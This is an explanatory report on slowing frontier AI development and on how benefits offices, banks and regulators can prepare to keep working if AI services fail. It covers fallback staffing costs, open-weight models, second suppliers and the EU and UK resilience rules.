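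*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

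The effect of such a wait depends on how often developers produce new models. Suppose a company finishes one every 180 days and uses each to build the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days at most, and a 14-day wait to 194. The delay would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Customers could use the new model during the wait, unless the government had blocked its release, so the wait would barely affect an organisation like the benefits office.

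Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic, which he leads, had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before he published the essay, so he had a financial reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, which suggests that developers worry about more than their position relative to each other.

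AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, who still advises the White House, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large AI companies can afford audits that would ruin a small competitor, so the charge is reasonable for rules that cover every developer. It is weaker against a law like New York's, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

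*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier argued that AI companies could slow down without Washington's permission. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show that he was right about individual companies and short periods. His reply does not address the competition the letter describes, because a company that waits a year can't make its rivals wait too. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

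Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the models can do. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, a 90-day wait between models would make little difference to most workplaces, which will take years to absorb the models they already have. Governments would also have more time to prepare than AI companies' forecasts suggest. But the same slowness would make it harder to stop relying on AI, because an agency that takes five years to reorganise around it is unlikely to undo the change within a few months.

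### Which objections concern dependence

An objection to slowing AI comes from dependence only if it would disappear in a world where nobody yet relied on AI or on investment in AI. Few of the objections made in 2026 meet this test.

| Objection to slowing or restricting AI | Made by | Without dependence, would it remain? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping progress would halt the economy | Sacks | No | Investment dependence |
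| Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first | Amodei, against a full pause | Yes | Rivalry |
| Society would lose future benefits, such as medical advances | Amodei, against a full pause | Yes | Gains not yet made |
| People are panicking about AI | Sacks | Yes | Risk |
| Rules would serve the largest developers | Sacks | Yes | Regulatory capture |

Only Sacks's claim about growth, judged exaggerated in the previous section, is about dependence. Bove reports that Sacks also made this claim while in office, telling technology leaders and lawmakers that slowing AI would badly damage economic growth. The claim is hard to reconcile with his later advice that companies were free to slow down, because if they all did, the lost investment would be the same as under a law. He could answer that they never would, and that others would replace any company that did, but that is an argument about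 competition rather than dependence.

In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) identifies a different obstacle: few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A voter can agree that AI is dangerous and still oppose a law that Anthropic helped to design. This distrust would also remain if societies did not depend on AI infrastructure.

If dependence were the main obstacle to a pause, governments could reduce it by training caseworkers and spreading financial losses more safely. Those measures wouldn't address a rival country that kept training stronger models. For that, governments would need inspections that both sides trusted. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they deeply distrusted each other. Data centres may be harder to inspect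 than missile silos, since inspectors would have to count the chips and also establish what they were computing.

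## Keeping alternatives usable: measures, costs and failures

A bank or a benefits office can prepare to work without its AI, though it can't make rival countries trust each other's inspections. Preparation costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it makes sense to start with the cheap measures, which show where the expensive ones are needed.

### Deciding what has to keep running

The hypothetical benefits office starts by listing every function that uses AI and ranking them by the harm that would follow if the AI stopped. It then sets a maximum tolerable outage for each function, the longest interruption before the harm becomes unacceptable.

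| Function | Harm after one day | Harm after four weeks | Maximum tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments | Some people can't buy food | Severe hardship | 1 day |
| New claims | Slight | 40,000 claims undecided | 10 working days |
| Routine letters | None | More complaints and phone calls | 6 weeks |
| Meeting summaries | None | None | No limit |

The ranking takes a few weeks of staff time. It fails if the list leaves out AI inside purchased software, which the Pentagon's contractors found hard to trace. The office learns of the gap when an outage stops work that is not on the list. The office should also be suspicious if department heads rate nearly everything as essential. British financial firms gave their highest importance rating to about 7 percent of their AI systems in 2026, down from 16 percent in 2024, according to Wraight. The number of such systems still rose,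 so the lower percentage does not mean the firms rely on AI less.

Writing down a maximum outage is nearly free, but it commits the office to paying for a fallback that starts soon enough:

$$\text{time to notice} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to start the fallback} \le \text{maximum tolerable outage}$$

Staff notice at once if the AI stops completely, but they might need eight working days to notice if it starts rejecting valid claims. Managers would then need two more days to decide and three to call up staff, so the office would exceed its limit for new claims by three days.

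Managers may also pick a limit that their existing arrangements meet, whether or not claimants could bear it. Two signs of this are a limit identical to the supplier's promised repair time and a limit that gets longer after a bad drill.

### Choosing a fallback

A fallback can be much simpler than the AI it replaces. For emergency payments, a benefits office could send every applicant a flat advance of €200 and correct the amount later. This would overpay some people, but it costs almost nothing to maintain as a fallback. Assessing new claims takes more judgement, so the fallback has to be trained people or another model.

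Fallbacks can fail because they rely on the system they are supposed to replace. The office may keep its list of reserve staff with the cloud company that has just failed, or its instructions may assume that AI has already sorted the files. People may also get worse at work they no longer do, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The simplest check is to count how many employees have decided a claim by hand in the past six months. If hardly anyone has, the office does not have a usable fallback.

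### What it costs to keep people in practice

Suppose the office keeps a reserve of 50 employees who normally do other work but can decide claims by hand. Each practises two days a month. At €300 a day per employee, the practice costs €360,000 a year. Trainers and test cases bring the total to €500,000.

The AI decides 2,000 claims each working day. During an outage, the reserve can decide 1,000 of them, at 20 claims per person, but its members' usual work stops, at a cost of €15,000 a day. Each undecided claim does €5 of harm per working day through emergency loans, late rent and complaints. Because undecided claims pile up, the harm grows with the square of the outage's length. Over *d* working days, the loss in euros without a reserve is

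$$5 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{d^2}{2} = 5{,}000\,d^2$$

With the reserve, it is

$$2{,}500\,d^2 + 15{,}000\,d$$

These formulas assume that the AI clears the backlog soon after it returns. Calling up the reserve is worthwhile only if the outage lasts more than six days. In every row of the next table, the office is without AI for an average of six working days a year.

| Invented figures, € thousand a year | Loss without reserve | Loss avoided by reserve | Cost of reserve | Net benefit |
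|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six one-day outages every year | 30 | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| One six-day outage every year | 180 | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| One 60-day outage every 10 years | 1,800 | 810 | 500 | 310 |
| One 120-day outage every 20 years | 3,600 | 1,710 | 500 | 1,210 |

The reserve is worth the money if outages are rare and long, but wasteful if they are frequent and short. Past experience is a poor guide to which case applies. If a 60-day outage has a 10 percent chance each year, there is a 59 percent chance that the office's records for the last five years contain none. Managers can instead work out how likely a long outage must be for the reserve to pay for itself. The yearly chance must be above about 6 percent for a 60-day outage, or 1.5 percent for a 120-day outage.

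The table probably overstates the benefit in the longest outage, because even an office with no reserve would hire and train people within 120 days. But the daily harm would also increase as claimants used up their savings.

A second supplier makes a bigger difference. If the office could switch within three weeks, a 60-day failure at one supplier would become a 15-day outage, and the reserve would save only about €34,000 a year. Paying people to stay in practice is therefore justified mainly by the risk of outages that hit every available supplier.

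Managers are likely to cut the reserve after several quiet years, or to let its members skip practice because they are busy with other work. Missed practice days are an early sign of both.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An office could also fall back on an open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. On a coding test based on work from Amazon's businesses, Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon (2026) puts Ergo's cost at $1.41 per task, which implies about $14 for Opus.

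Comparing Ergo with having no AI is more relevant to choosing a fallback than comparing it with Opus, as a company would when choosing its everyday model. Suppose programmers immediately spot each task the model fails and do it themselves for $200.

| Cost of 100 coding tasks, $ | AI | Programmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,410 | 3,000 | 4,410 |
| Ergo | 141 | 7,000 | 7,141 |
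| No AI | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A company that lost Opus and switched to Ergo would keep more than four-fifths of its savings from AI. But it would need more than twice as many programmers, because they would have to handle 35 tasks instead of 15. Unnoticed failures would make Ergo look better than it is.

The gap between the models depends heavily on the task. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5 percent and Opus 60.1 percent, but Ergo was slightly ahead on DeepSWE, a public coding test. Ergo also beat two previous-generation closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on Amazon's main coding test, so a company that managed with those could probably manage with Ergo. The alternatives from other countries did less well on that test, with China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 58.6 percent and France's Mistral Large 4 scoring 39.4 percent.

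Running an open-weight model is harder than downloading it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, could hold them and leave room for users' requests. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, renting eight would cost about $140,000 a year. An office could save most of this by renting them only when an outage began, but many other customers would be looking for chips on the same day.

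If the office runs Ergo in the same cloud as its usual model, one failure can stop both, which is the dependence it wanted to avoid. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips, and according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, it was unclear how easy it would initially be to run the model elsewhere. The office also needs at least two engineers who can operate the model, in case one is ill, and a lawyer to check that the licence allows the intended use.

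An office's open-weight fallback model probably no longer works if nobody has run the office's own test cases through it since the last software update. Even a well-maintained fallback won't help an office that loses its computing power or decides to stop using AI.

### Rehearsing without AI

Drills reveal problems that plans miss, such as a manual form that staff can only print from the system that is down. The office might begin by talking through an outage in a meeting, then switch off the AI for one team, and finally for everyone. A full day without AI would cost about €17,500 by the formula used for the reserve, less than 4 percent of the reserve's annual cost. Interrupting emergency payments is too risky, so staff should rehearse those on copies of old cases.

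A drill tests little if managers announce it weeks ahead, pick a quiet day and give the work to their best people. If several drills in a row reveal nothing to fix, they are probably too easy. The office should record how long staff took to make the first manual decision, how many they made that day and how many were wrong.

The office could have a different team work without AI for one month each year, to find out whether people could keep working that way for longer than a day.

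### Moving data and work to another supplier

An office that wants to change suppliers needs its data in a form that another company can use. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch since 12 September 2025. A contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. The provider can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Providers may still charge customers for the direct costs of switching, but only until 12 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services.

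The Act applies to companies that sell cloud services to customers in the EU, wherever the seller is based and whatever the customer's industry. It clearly covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Its definition of a cloud service does not mention AI models, but it is probably broad enough to include those that OpenAI and Anthropic run for their customers. The Act does not apply to models that customers run on their own machines, because those customers have no service to leave.

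When it changes providers, the customer can take its files, and probably its prompts and usage records, but the old provider keeps its model. If a supplier has adapted a model to the office's past claims, the office can take the claims but has to pay somebody else to repeat the adaptation. Prompts written for one model may also work badly with another. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants warned that changing providers could become harder as firms build models into systems of AI agents.

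The right to switch works too slowly for a sudden cut-off. With two months' notice and a 30-day move, the office would wait about three months, whereas in June customers lost two Anthropic models almost overnight. The office therefore needs a recent copy of its data in advance. Keeping one is fairly cheap, since it takes storage and a few days of an engineer's time each quarter. The usual danger is that the export is unusable, for example because it contains every document but not the links between documents and claimants. The office won't know whether its copy is usable until someone has loaded it into another system.

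### Two suppliers with one point of failure

Contracts with two AI developers protect a customer only against failures that the two don't share. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, may both run a customer's requests in the same cloud company's data centres. In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

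Suppose each of two developers has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in any year. If the causes are separate, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000, and the failures would probably fall in different months. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cloud company, the chance is about 1 in 200, and both stop at the same moment. The second contract still halves the risk, but a manager who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 50.

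A shared chip supplier causes a slower problem. If Nvidia stopped delivering, neither developer could add capacity or replace chips as they wore out. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so a customer could pair Google's Gemini with Ergo running on Amazon's chips, and the two would share neither a cloud nor a chip designer. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips for Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

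To find out whether its suppliers rely on the same infrastructure, an office has to ask each one every year which cloud company, region and chips it uses, because the answers change. This takes little time, but small customers may not get an answer. Two services that slow down or fail together, even for a few minutes, probably share some infrastructure.

Avoiding a shared cloud costs much more than asking about it. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, so if one fails, the others are already working, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. But a company that does this has to pay for spare capacity and keep its software compatible with every cloud it uses.

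The trade body techUK argues that British finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, and emphasises control and choice instead. Ownership is unnecessary for many services, but a choice between two suppliers offers little control during an outage if both rely on the same data centre. A second supplier also doesn't remedy every failure. The first annual report under the EU's financial resilience law found that third parties caused only a third of technology failures (reported in Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

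### Why companies spend too little on resilience

When a bank's systems fail, shops can't take payments and other banks wait for money, but the bank doesn't pay for most of this harm. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance each year of a long outage that would cost it €10 million and everyone else €40 million. A separate back-up system would prevent the outage but would cost €1.5 million a year. On average, it would save the bank €0.5 million a year and society as a whole €2.5 million. The bank will not buy it, although society would be €1 million a year better off if it did.

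Banks have some reason to be reliable, since customers may leave after an outage. This reason is weakest when every bank is down at once, because customers then have nowhere better to go. Customers also can't easily tell in advance which banks have prepared, so a careful bank has higher costs and gains little from preparing.

Back-up plans can also conflict. If ten banks intend to move to the same second supplier, and it has spare capacity for three, each plan looks sound but most would fail. Only someone who can see all ten plans can detect the problem. In Britain, 40 percent of financial firms already rate critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern, and Wraight reports that 63 percent expect to do so within one to three years. But a concerned firm may still have no reason to pay for protection that mostly helps others.

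### What financial regulators can require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, keep a register of technology contracts and plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions. These duties apply whichever AI company a firm uses.

DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with the data in firms' registers. PwC Legal says they considered how much firms relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Each must pay annual fees and appoint a legal entity to deal with the authorities, according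 to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

The authorities can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. This threat is credible only if the banks could manage without the service, so the law works best for the suppliers that are easiest to replace. Regulators may also have limited control over American cloud companies, even though Dora's third-party list includes some of their European subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

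Britain has a separate regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and three regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Oversight covers only the services whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own back-up plans.

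| Law | Customers it protects | AI providers it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Cloud customers in any industry | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and probably OpenAI and Anthropic | Gives no protection in a sudden cut-off |
| DORA, direct oversight | EU financial firms | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle | No specialist AI developer |
| UK critical third parties | UK financial firms | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | No specialist AI developer |

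Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regulators directly oversee a bank's supplier if the bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The oversight of Amazon's service does not cover Anthropic's decisions to change or withdraw a model. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) report that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that DORA's direct oversight could extend to specialist AI developers.

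Neither financial regime protects a benefits office or a hospital. A government can provide some of this protection without a new law, because it is the customer. It can require its suppliers to name the cloud providers they use, give notice before they withdraw a model and take part in drills. It could also pay for a reserve of caseworkers that several offices share. This would cost less than a separate reserve for each office and would work well if one office lost its AI, but the reserve would be far too small if they all lost it on the same day.
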